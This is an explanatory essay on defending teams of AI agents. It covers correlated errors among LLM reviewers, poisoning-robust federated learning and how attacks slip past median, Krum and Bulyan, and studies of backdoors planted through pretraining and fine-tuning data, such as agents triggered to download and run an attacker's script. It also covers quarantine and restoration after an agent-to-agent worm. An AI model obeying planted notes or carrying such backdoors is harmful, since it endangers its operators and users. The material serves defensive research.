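Tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent's position in the network matters a great deal. In a star-shaped network without confidence weighting, the group answered 90 per cent of safety questions correctly when its one strong agent was at the centre, but only 10 per cent when a weak agent was there. These percentages are rough because they come from ten questions.

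Lee and colleagues compared three networks of seven agents. The table shows how the agents' average accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they exchanged answers with the attacker present.

| Network | Weighting by claimed confidence: maths / common sense | Scoring by the receiver: maths / common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to tolerate faults | −8.7 / −32.4 | +3.0 / −1.9 |
| Every agent connected | −10.4 / −54.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
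| Random connections | −17.5 / −48.5 | +1.7 / −2.8 |

The method of weighing answers mattered much more than the network. Receiver scoring mainly prevented harm, since the agents were about as accurate after the exchange as before. The common-sense test used newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but had only 30 questions.

*ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstand random failures better when they have more agents and more connections. But adding connections is riskier when a worm is present, because every connection that carries free text can also carry a payload. A team can avoid this conflict by having its agents vote before they read each other's answers and by sending only the votes over the extra connections.

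### When the voters fail together

A common-cause failure is one flaw or one payload that defeats several components at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a malicious change fools all five reviewers, for example because it includes an instruction that their shared model obeys. If the reviewers otherwise fail independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

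or about 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Adding reviewers barely helps.

| Reviewers | No common cause | 1% chance that one payload fools all | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Five reviewers with a 1 per cent common-cause risk are much safer than nine with a 5 per cent risk.

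Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, which ran all 27 on a million more.

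Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both.

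Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They claimed only that multi-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

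### How often different language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.9 per cent.

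Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Replacing a weak reviewer with a stronger one may therefore reduce mistakes but make the reviewer more likely to share the mistakes of other models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent at a correlation of 0.2.

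In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The vote also let weaker models overrule the best one.

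Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. If two models' answers compress well together, they share patterns. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they compared this measure with shared mistakes on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help predict shared failure, which was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least.

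These studies used test questions, so none of them measured the chance that one payload fools several models. That chance could be lower than their results suggest, because a payload tuned to one model may fail on another, or higher, because an attacker can tune one payload to every model in the vote, as in *Agent Smith*. To estimate the common-cause risk for a particular team, a designer would have to attack all the reviewers together and count how often a majority fails.

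### Choosing what to vary

The easiest option is to add copies of the same model. Five copies cost about five times as much to run as one, and they reduce random errors, such as when a model follows a malicious note on one reading but not on the next. They don't protect against a backdoor in the shared model, and they help little against a payload that the model reliably follows.

Using different models removes some of these shared weaknesses, though Tieman and Markou's results suggest that even quite different models fail together more often than chance would predict. The team also has to maintain several sets of instructions, deal with several suppliers and test each model separately. If only one model is good enough for the job, the others may make the vote less accurate.

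Another option is to give the reviewers different inputs. One could read the code, another could see only the results of running it in a sandbox, and ordinary software could check the package's fingerprint. A malicious comment in the code would then reach only one of them. Any single reviewer should be able to stop the release, because an attack may be visible in only one kind of evidence and a majority vote would then miss it. This rule will block more legitimate work. If five reviewers each wrongly and independently reject 5 per cent of good changes, together they will block about 23 per cent.

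Some systems can stop with little harm when their components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected themselves if their outputs differed, because the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A team of coding agents can usually delay a release without much harm, but an urgent security fix needs a person who can quickly settle the disagreement.

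Using versions from different builders can protect against faults in the agent framework or the tools as well as in the models. Historically, N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have greatly lowered this cost and that people are experimenting with the method again. But if one model writes every version, it may repeat the same mistake in each. Versions from different builders can also install the same malicious package, and all will reproduce any error in the specification.

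## Limiting one contributor's influence on a jointly trained model

A vote among agents offers little protection if an attacker helped to train the model they all run on. Suppose ten software companies each run a team of 20 agents, and want to improve their shared model using their own code and bug reports without showing these to each other. They can use federated learning, in which participants exchange changes to a model instead of data:

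1. A server sends the current model to all ten companies.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each company returns an update, a long list of numbers that says how far to move each of the model's parameters.
4. The server combines the ten updates, applies the result and starts the next round.

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) explains that in FedAvg, the original method, the server averages the participants' updates. A malicious participant can plant false examples in its own training data or edit its update before sending it. The server has no access to the data, so it can only check the updates themselves.

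If nine companies send 1.0 for some parameter and the tenth sends −100, the average is −9.1 and the parameter moves the wrong way. An attacker who knows what the others sent can set the average to any value, for example by sending −19 to make it −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one participant that behaves arbitrarily. Taking the median of the ten values instead of the average would still give 1.0.

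### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

For each parameter, the server sorts the values it received and takes the middle one, the median. If more than half the participants are honest, the median can't fall outside the range of honest values.

The trimmed mean keeps more of the honest information. The server decides how many malicious participants, m, it wants to tolerate, drops the m highest and m lowest values for each parameter, and averages the rest. With m = 1, it would drop the −100 and one of the 1.0s, leaving an average of 1.0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to

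α/√s + 1/√(sk)

where α is the malicious share of participants, s the number of training examples each one holds and k the number of participants. If every participant has four times as much data, the attackers' part of the error halves. The median has an extra error term of 1/s but needs weaker assumptions about the data.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n participants, the server does the following:

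1. It calculates the squared distance from each update to every other.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − m − 2 smallest of these distances.
3. It uses the update with the lowest total and discards all the others.

In the example, each update's score is the sum of seven squared distances. An honest update scores 0, while the attacker's scores 7 × 101², or 71,407.

A year later, El Mhamdi and other researchers pointed out a weakness of Krum in large models, as *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) recounts. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically vary by 0.01 on each. These differences add up, so two honest updates are about 14 apart. An attacker that sends the exact average for every parameter but one can move that one by almost 10, about a thousand times the normal variation, and its update will still be no farther from the honest updates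 than they are from each other. El Mhamdi's remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates and then takes a trimmed mean of them.

| Rule | Malicious participants tolerated among n | If n is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0 |
| Median, trimmed mean | Fewer than n/2 | 4 |
| Krum | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 3 |
| Bulyan | At most (n − 3)/4 | 1 |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum that raises its limit to n/2. These limits assume that every participant's data come from the same source, so honest updates resemble each other. That assumption often fails in federated learning, where participants join because they have different data.

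### Honest participants who look like attackers

Suppose four of the ten companies write medical software, and their data push a parameter to −1 while the other six push it to 1. The average is 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean with m = 4 are both 1. The model would learn nothing about this parameter from the medical companies, even though nobody has attacked the model. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some robust rules work well when participants have similar data and less well when their data differ.

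Differences between honest participants also give an attacker more room. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a version of Krum. The squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean, where

κ = 6(1 + m/(n − 2m))

With ten participants, κ is 6.75 for one attacker and 18 for four. The error bound is large when the honest participants disagree a lot and zero when they agree exactly, whatever the attackers do.

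The median has a similar problem even with few participants. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, while the honest average is 0.1. The model therefore moves in the wrong direction, even though the attackers' values are easy to spot and the median is not close to them.

### Changes small enough to pass as normal

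Attackers can also avoid looking unusual by staying within the normal spread of honest values. Baruch and colleagues measured how far a group of attackers could move each parameter this way. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, they need only two honest ones on their side of the median to form a majority. The researchers calculated that all 24 can then send a value 1.75 standard deviations from the mean and expect it to become the median. The attackers don't need to see anyone else's data, because they can estimate the mean and the spread from their own.

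The next round starts from the shifted model, and the attackers push it in the same direction again. Baruch and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers with 51 participants. In one test, a fifth of the participants moved every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 24 per cent made smaller changes to plant a backdoor that would make the model misclassify any picture with a bright square in the corner.

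| Server's rule | Accuracy lost, as a share of normal accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

These figures are for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The plain average did best because it diluted the attack. When 24 per cent of participants shift a value by 1.5 standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum did worst because it uses only the update closest to the centre, which was often an attacker's. Even when attackers made up just 5 per cent of participants, they reduced the accuracy of the model trained with Krum by a third.

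Averaging remains unsafe despite this result, because one participant can ruin an average with a single huge value. Baruch and colleagues suggest having one attacker do this while the others stay inconspicuous. The backdoor also worked every time against plain averaging when the attackers made larger changes and the model was trained on an easier set of handwritten digits.

Later attacks are tailored to the defence. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that search for the most harmful update a given rule will still accept. *Stealth by Conformity* finds robust rules vulnerable even to an attacker who can't see the server or its rule and has to work out what it accepts. The 2026 design tries to combine both approaches by removing updates that are unlike the rest, then averaging what remains, with less weight on borderline cases. This should limit the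 effect of huge values and still dilute small ones somewhat, but updates made to resemble honest ones may pass the filter.

### Inspecting updates while keeping them private

Every rule except the average requires access to individual updates. But an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server.

Pairs of participants can hide their individual updates from the server by agreeing on random numbers that cancel out. If company A wants to send 1.0 and company B wants to send −100, they might agree on 37. A adds it and sends 38, and B subtracts it and sends −137. The total is still −99, so the server can calculate the average correctly. But it can't tell which company sent the extreme value, and it can't calculate a median or run Krum, because both require the individual values.

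*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two partial solutions. PEAR measures how similar the updates are while they are still encrypted and weights each one accordingly. FedGT borrows group testing from medicine, where laboratories test several blood samples mixed together. For example, nine companies could form a three-by-three grid, with the server receiving only the total of each row and column. If eight send 1 and one sends −100, one row and one column will each total −98 instead of 3, so the server can identify the attacker as the company where they cross.

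The server then learns more than it would from one total for all nine companies, so the companies lose some privacy. Grouping also hides small changes. A shift of one standard deviation by one company is only 0.58 standard deviations of a three-company total, because the total includes the normal variation of all three.

### Whether a large training set dilutes poison

Averaging diluted the small changes in Baruch and colleagues' tests, and it seems likely that a huge training set would dilute a few malicious documents too. This matters well beyond federated learning because developers first train most language models on text from the public web (pretraining), so anyone who can publish a web page is a potential contributor.

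Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. For the two smallest models, they also tried half and double the amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

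Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

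The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If an attacker needed 0.1 per cent, as one earlier study had assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them.

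A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole set:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

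For an 80 per cent success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

### What the 250 documents do not show

The pretraining tests used behaviour that is easy to teach and does little harm. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. The fine-tuning tests involved harmful requests, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually control more closely than web text.

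The study also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a developer's later safety training. In separate tests, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, and training on German questions answered in English almost removed it. But those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely.

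Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They put models through a complete training process, first training them on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then turning them into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a legitimate user's request.

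| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated the rule as fact. In the largest model, the rate with the file path was only 3.2 per cent for documents that imitated a conversation with an agent.

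The attack became much weaker with fewer documents. In one series of runs with the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 20 per cent of prompts at the full dose of about 500,000 documents, but on only 1.4 per cent with 2,500, which is still ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed. An intermediate dose gave 0.8 per cent, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order to chance, since they ran each lower dose only once. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and harmful actions may need many more to work reliably.

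Other studies of later training disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used text injected into public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. This general preference did not depend on a trigger, so normal training may correct it more easily than triggered behaviour that never appears during that training.

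The effect of poisoning also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.1 per cent of pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four aims, but not for making the model ignore its safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning (2 per cent) created a backdoor with a success rate of over 90 per cent. Later clean training on people's preferences deactivated it.

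### When clean data makes poison stronger

The number of poisoned examples needed isn't constant for every successful attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the potency of its fine-tuning attack depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned.

Adding clean data can sometimes activate poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture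 answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

According to the researchers, every poisoned example contains both the task (writing number lists) and the trigger (the name), so a model trained only on these examples can link German to the task. That link has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task but no link to German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task. Longer training doesn't account for the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

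The proportion of poisoned examples matters more than the size of the dataset. In sets of 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 59 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. The effect still disappeared below a minimum number of poisoned examples. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, so extra data is not always dangerous. In one run, Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, also learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

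Checking each of the ten companies' contributions separately therefore isn't enough. A test model trained on one company's data could show nothing wrong, and so could one trained on the other nine companies' data, yet a model trained on all of the data could still have a backdoor.

General quality tests are unlikely to find it either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of general quality as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The paper doesn't measure backdoors, but its formula implies that this loss approaches zero as the poisoned share does. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 for the clean one.

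### What an operator can check

An operator can start by controlling who contributes. A rule that works only while fewer than half the participants are malicious will fail if an attacker can register 11 false companies alongside ten real ones. For web data, the operator needs to know where each document came from and whether it has changed since someone approved it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. That share is about 40,000 images. After a web address is listed, it may expire and get a new owner, who can replace the image before anyone downloads it. A digital fingerprint of the image, made at the time of listing, would reveal the change.

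The next check limits how much each contributor can change the model. If the server limits every value to between −2 and 2, the attacker's −100 becomes −2 and the average of the ten updates is 0.7, still in the right direction. Small changes would pass this limit, but the server can also add up each participant's deviations over many rounds. The defences Baruch and colleagues describe treat each round separately. If honest deviations are random, they mostly cancel, so after 100 rounds their total is typically about ten standard deviations. A participant that shifts a value by half a standard deviation each round would reach 50 standard deviations. An honest company with unusual data would also stand out, so a high total is a reason to investigate a participant rather than exclude it. An attacker with several accounts could also lower each account's total by alternating between them.

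The operator can limit the amount of text each source contributes to the training documents. With a limit of ten documents per website, an attacker would need 25 websites to place 250 documents. The limit should cover length as well as number because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data could just make it longer. The operator can also compare models trained with and without each contributor's data, which takes eleven training runs for ten companies. To find a backdoor, the test inputs for these models have to include the trigger. Names and phrases that occur in only one company's data are worth trying as triggers, though most will be harmless.

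Finally, the operator needs records that let it withdraw a contribution. To remove a bad update, the server would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the attacker joined and repeat the later rounds without the attacker. Subtracting the update from the finished model isn't enough, because the honest participants calculated their later updates from a model that already contained it. If the server also kept every update as evidence, ten full-size updates a round for a 16-gigabyte model would fill 160 terabytes in 1,000 rounds. Under secure aggregation, the server can't keep individual updates because it can't see them.

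For pretraining data, the record needs to show which documents the model was trained on and when. Even then, going back to an earlier copy may save very little of the training. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the data, the first will on average appear about 0.4 per cent of the way through training, so the last clean copy will be barely trained.

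## Quarantining, cleaning and restoring an infected component

An infected agent is easier to restore than a poisoned model, because clean copies of its instructions and software usually exist. But the payload may also be in the sources the agent reads, so a restored agent could be reinfected when it reads them again.

In the earlier example of the poisoned web page, a coding agent in the team of 20 saved a note in the shared memory recommending a malicious package. About six other agents installed the package, which stole their passwords. Suppose the operator finds out six days later.

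### The procedure in order

| Step | What the operator does | Cost to normal work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop scheduled runs | Pauses timers, automatic retries and start-up jobs | Nightly tests and planned releases wait |
| 2. Cut outgoing messages and writes | Closes the message channel, makes the memory store read-only, blocks outside connections and revokes access tokens | Agents cannot hand over or save work |
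| 3. Preserve evidence | Copies logs, memory, settings and package lists to storage the agents cannot reach | The stoppage lasts longer |
| 4. Find every carrier | Searches everything that agents load or install | Skilled staff leave other work |
| 5. Restore carriers, then agents | Rebuilds the memory store, files and packages before starting fresh agents | Some recent work is lost |
| 6. Replace credentials | Issues new tokens and passwords | Services that relied on the old ones fail until someone updates them |
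| 7. Reconnect in stages | Returns a few agents and permissions at a time | The team works below capacity |

The operator stops the infection before collecting evidence, because copying the logs may take hours. The operator then collects the evidence before cleaning the agents, because resetting an agent deletes its context, which may hold the only record of the web page. The operator revokes the old credentials early, because the thief can use them from anywhere, but issues new ones only after the agents are clean, because otherwise the package would steal those too.

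Agents can load a payload from many places besides memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists start-up prompts, add-ons, tool descriptions, search indexes and stored summaries, among others. It also describes Mini Shai-Hulud, a package worm from May 2026 that added start-up commands to the settings of a coding agent and a code editor. The commands ran the worm's password-stealing code again and looked for other projects on the machine to copy themselves into. Clearing the agent's conversation or replacing its model would have left these commands in place.

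Step 5 deals with carriers before agents because a carrier can reinfect a restored agent. If the operator restored nineteen agents while the note was still in the shared memory, they would all load it at their next session. If each had a 0.3 chance of obeying it per session, about six would be reinfected after one session and, if the chances are independent, about 97 per cent would have obeyed at least once after ten. Replacing an infected agent with a copy of a sound one, as INFA-GUARD does with attackers, has the same weakness, because the copy reads the same memory. Cleaning the memory while an infected agent can still write to it doesn't work either, because the agent may save the note again.

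Reconnection needs stages because two groups of agents that are safe apart may not be safe together. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka supposes that an infected agent in group N infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in group S. One in group S infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in N. An infection would die out in either group alone, but when they are connected the reproduction number is 1.09. If a and d are the numbers within the two groups, both below 1, and b and c are the numbers between them, the combined infection grows when

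bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. The operator therefore has to watch for new infections after each reconnection, even if every group passed its tests separately.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

The best-known estimate comes from *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003). In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. The researchers simulated a similar worm that made each infected machine try ten random internet addresses a second. They compared two responses, one that isolated each infected machine by blocking its address and one that blocked any traffic containing the worm's code. They counted a response as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, it kept infections to at most 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

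Isolating infected machines stopped the outbreak only if it happened within 20 minutes of infection. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 360,000 vulnerable machines, about one in 12,000 random attempts finds a target. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine finds one every 20 minutes on average. If it is isolated sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out.

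Defenders could take up to two hours to block the worm's code, because one description of the code is enough to block every copy. For a worm ten times as fast, they had to isolate infected machines within 3 minutes or block the code within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 per cent.

These limits apply when every network takes part. When only the 100 best-connected networks blocked the code, they covered 99.7 per cent of routes between networks, but the faster worm still infected at least 18 per cent of machines through the remaining routes, however quickly those networks reacted. Blocking at the borders of customer networks worked less well. Even the slower worm infected over a quarter of machines when three quarters of customer networks blocked it with a two-hour reaction time.

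In the team of 20, suspending an agent is like isolating a machine, and blocking the malicious note or package is like blocking the worm's code. If the other nineteen agents read an infected agent's notes every round, and each reading has a 5 per cent chance of infecting the reader, the agent infects an average of 0.95 others a round. The operator therefore has about one round to suspend it before it infects another. If a round lasts ten minutes, a person who has to read an alarm and decide what to do will often be too late.

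Blocking the payload allows more time to respond than isolation does, if the payload's form stays the same. Moore and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if a worm changes its code on every machine, because each version would need a separate description. In the *AgentWorm* trials, packages stayed identical from agent to agent, but text changed at every hand-off, so a filter for a note's exact wording might miss later versions.

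The operator can limit the damage from false alarms by automating only steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding an agent's messages and writes, and leaving deletion and restoration to people.

### Slowing the infection to gain time

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed gaining time by limiting how often a machine can contact new machines. An infected machine tries to contact as many new machines as it can, while an uninfected one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, so the limit slows the worm much more than it slows normal work.

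*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle. A machine can connect freely to the five addresses it used most recently. Requests to connect to other addresses wait in a queue, which releases one address a second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the machine cannot open any more connections.

The throttle stopped the Nimda worm on an infected machine in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. A test worm that attempted 20 connections a second took 5.4 seconds to stop, and five of its connections got out. Nimda infected all 16 machines on a network without throttles in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow it down. With throttles on three quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it could not spread.

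The throttle seemed to interfere little with normal work. Researchers who installed it reported no problems, and it did not misidentify any of the recorded legitimate traffic as a worm, though Twycross and Williamson describe these results as preliminary. Because the throttle delays unusual connections before it blocks anything, most mistakes delay a connection by only a second or two. Its main weakness is that a worm contacting less than one new machine a second never fills the queue.

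The team of 20 could let each agent write freely to the five colleagues it contacted last, but to only one other colleague every ten minutes. An infected agent would then need 140 minutes to reach the remaining 14, and an alarm could go off as soon as several messages were waiting. The planning agent would need a higher limit because it assigns work to everyone.

The limit does nothing about the shared memory, where one note reaches all nineteen other agents. The operator could hold each new note there for an hour before other agents can read it, but this would also delay genuine fixes by an hour.

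### Restoring from a known state

The operator needs a clean version to restore from. A signed baseline records the approved version of each component, including the model, instructions, add-ons and settings, with a digital signature that reveals any later change. Matsuoka recommends treating every change to these components as a new release that needs a security check. Under this rule, an agent can no longer improve its own standing instructions, and even small corrections have to wait for approval.

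The shared memory changes too often for a signed baseline, so the team relies on backups. If the operator finds an infection after six days but the team keeps backups for only five, even the oldest backup contains the malicious note, and restoring it would bring the infection back. Keeping daily copies for two weeks and monthly copies for a year reaches back much further and takes only 26 copies. The agents' credentials must not give access to these copies, since a payload could delete them.

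Restoring an old backup also loses good work. If the memory store records who wrote each entry and what it was based on, the operator can restore a copy from before the infection and add back later entries that have no connection to the payload. Suppose 400 of 10,000 notes came from infected agents or drew on their work. At a minute each, one person could review those 400 in just under seven hours. Without records of authorship and sources, the operator would have to review or discard everything written in the six days.

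### Restoring components before any alarm

The operator can also restore components on a schedule, since an infected one may behave normally for a long time. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* adds scheduled recovery to their earlier agreement method, which works only while fewer than a third of the copies of a service are faulty. An attacker who could otherwise take over one copy a month until a third were faulty then has to take over that many within a short window. The researchers could reduce this window to between two and ten minutes with little effect on response times.

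Each copy of the service has a timer that an attacker cannot change, which regularly starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory. The copy gets new keys for its messages, so an attacker who learned the old ones cannot impersonate it. It then checks its stored data and fetches anything missing or corrupt from the other copies. The copies stagger their recoveries to keep the service running. A separate chip holds each copy's private key, so the scheme depends on hardware as well as software.

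If the team of 20 rebuilt one agent every half hour, each agent would be rebuilt every ten hours. If each rebuild took five minutes, the team would lose less than 1 per cent of its capacity. The rebuilds would remove even unnoticed payloads from the agents' own files.

Rebuilding an agent would not clean the shared memory. Castro and Liskov's copies can correct each other because each holds its own version of the data, but the team has only one store. Extra copies of that store would not help, because they would all contain the note. A rebuilt agent also has the same weaknesses, so the same attack can infect it again.

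### Payloads that wait

A dormant payload may outlast both the investigation and the backups. Matsuoka analyses an extreme case, which he calls Order 66 after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders. Many agents hold the same hidden rule, such as to delete every file they can reach when a certain combination of words appears. Months later, an ordinary-looking email contains those words. The rule might have come with the model or an add-on, an attacker might have planted it in the agents' memory after deployment, or it might have spread from agent to agent.

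The rule can cause large-scale damage only if it is present, survives until needed and receives its trigger, the agents have permission to act on targets they can alter, and the operator's containment and recovery fail. Matsuoka proves that blocking any one of these conditions is enough to prevent such damage, however the rule arrived. An operator who cannot block any of them completely has to close several routes together, for example by stopping both the widespread delivery of triggers and the spread between agents. Scanning only new models and add-ons would not stop a rule planted later in memory.

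The proof follows from how he defines the scenario and does not show that the scenario is likely. He carried out no new attacks, and his numbers for spread are invented. The evidence for the individual steps comes from other people's experiments and from real incidents. *AgentPoison*, for example, planted a triggered rule in an agent's memory without changing its model, and the attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time on average. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

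From this, Matsuoka infers that the whole sequence is technically credible. He found no public record of it happening in the material he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, and no public confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. He also warns that success rates from separate experiments may not hold when an attacker combines the steps.

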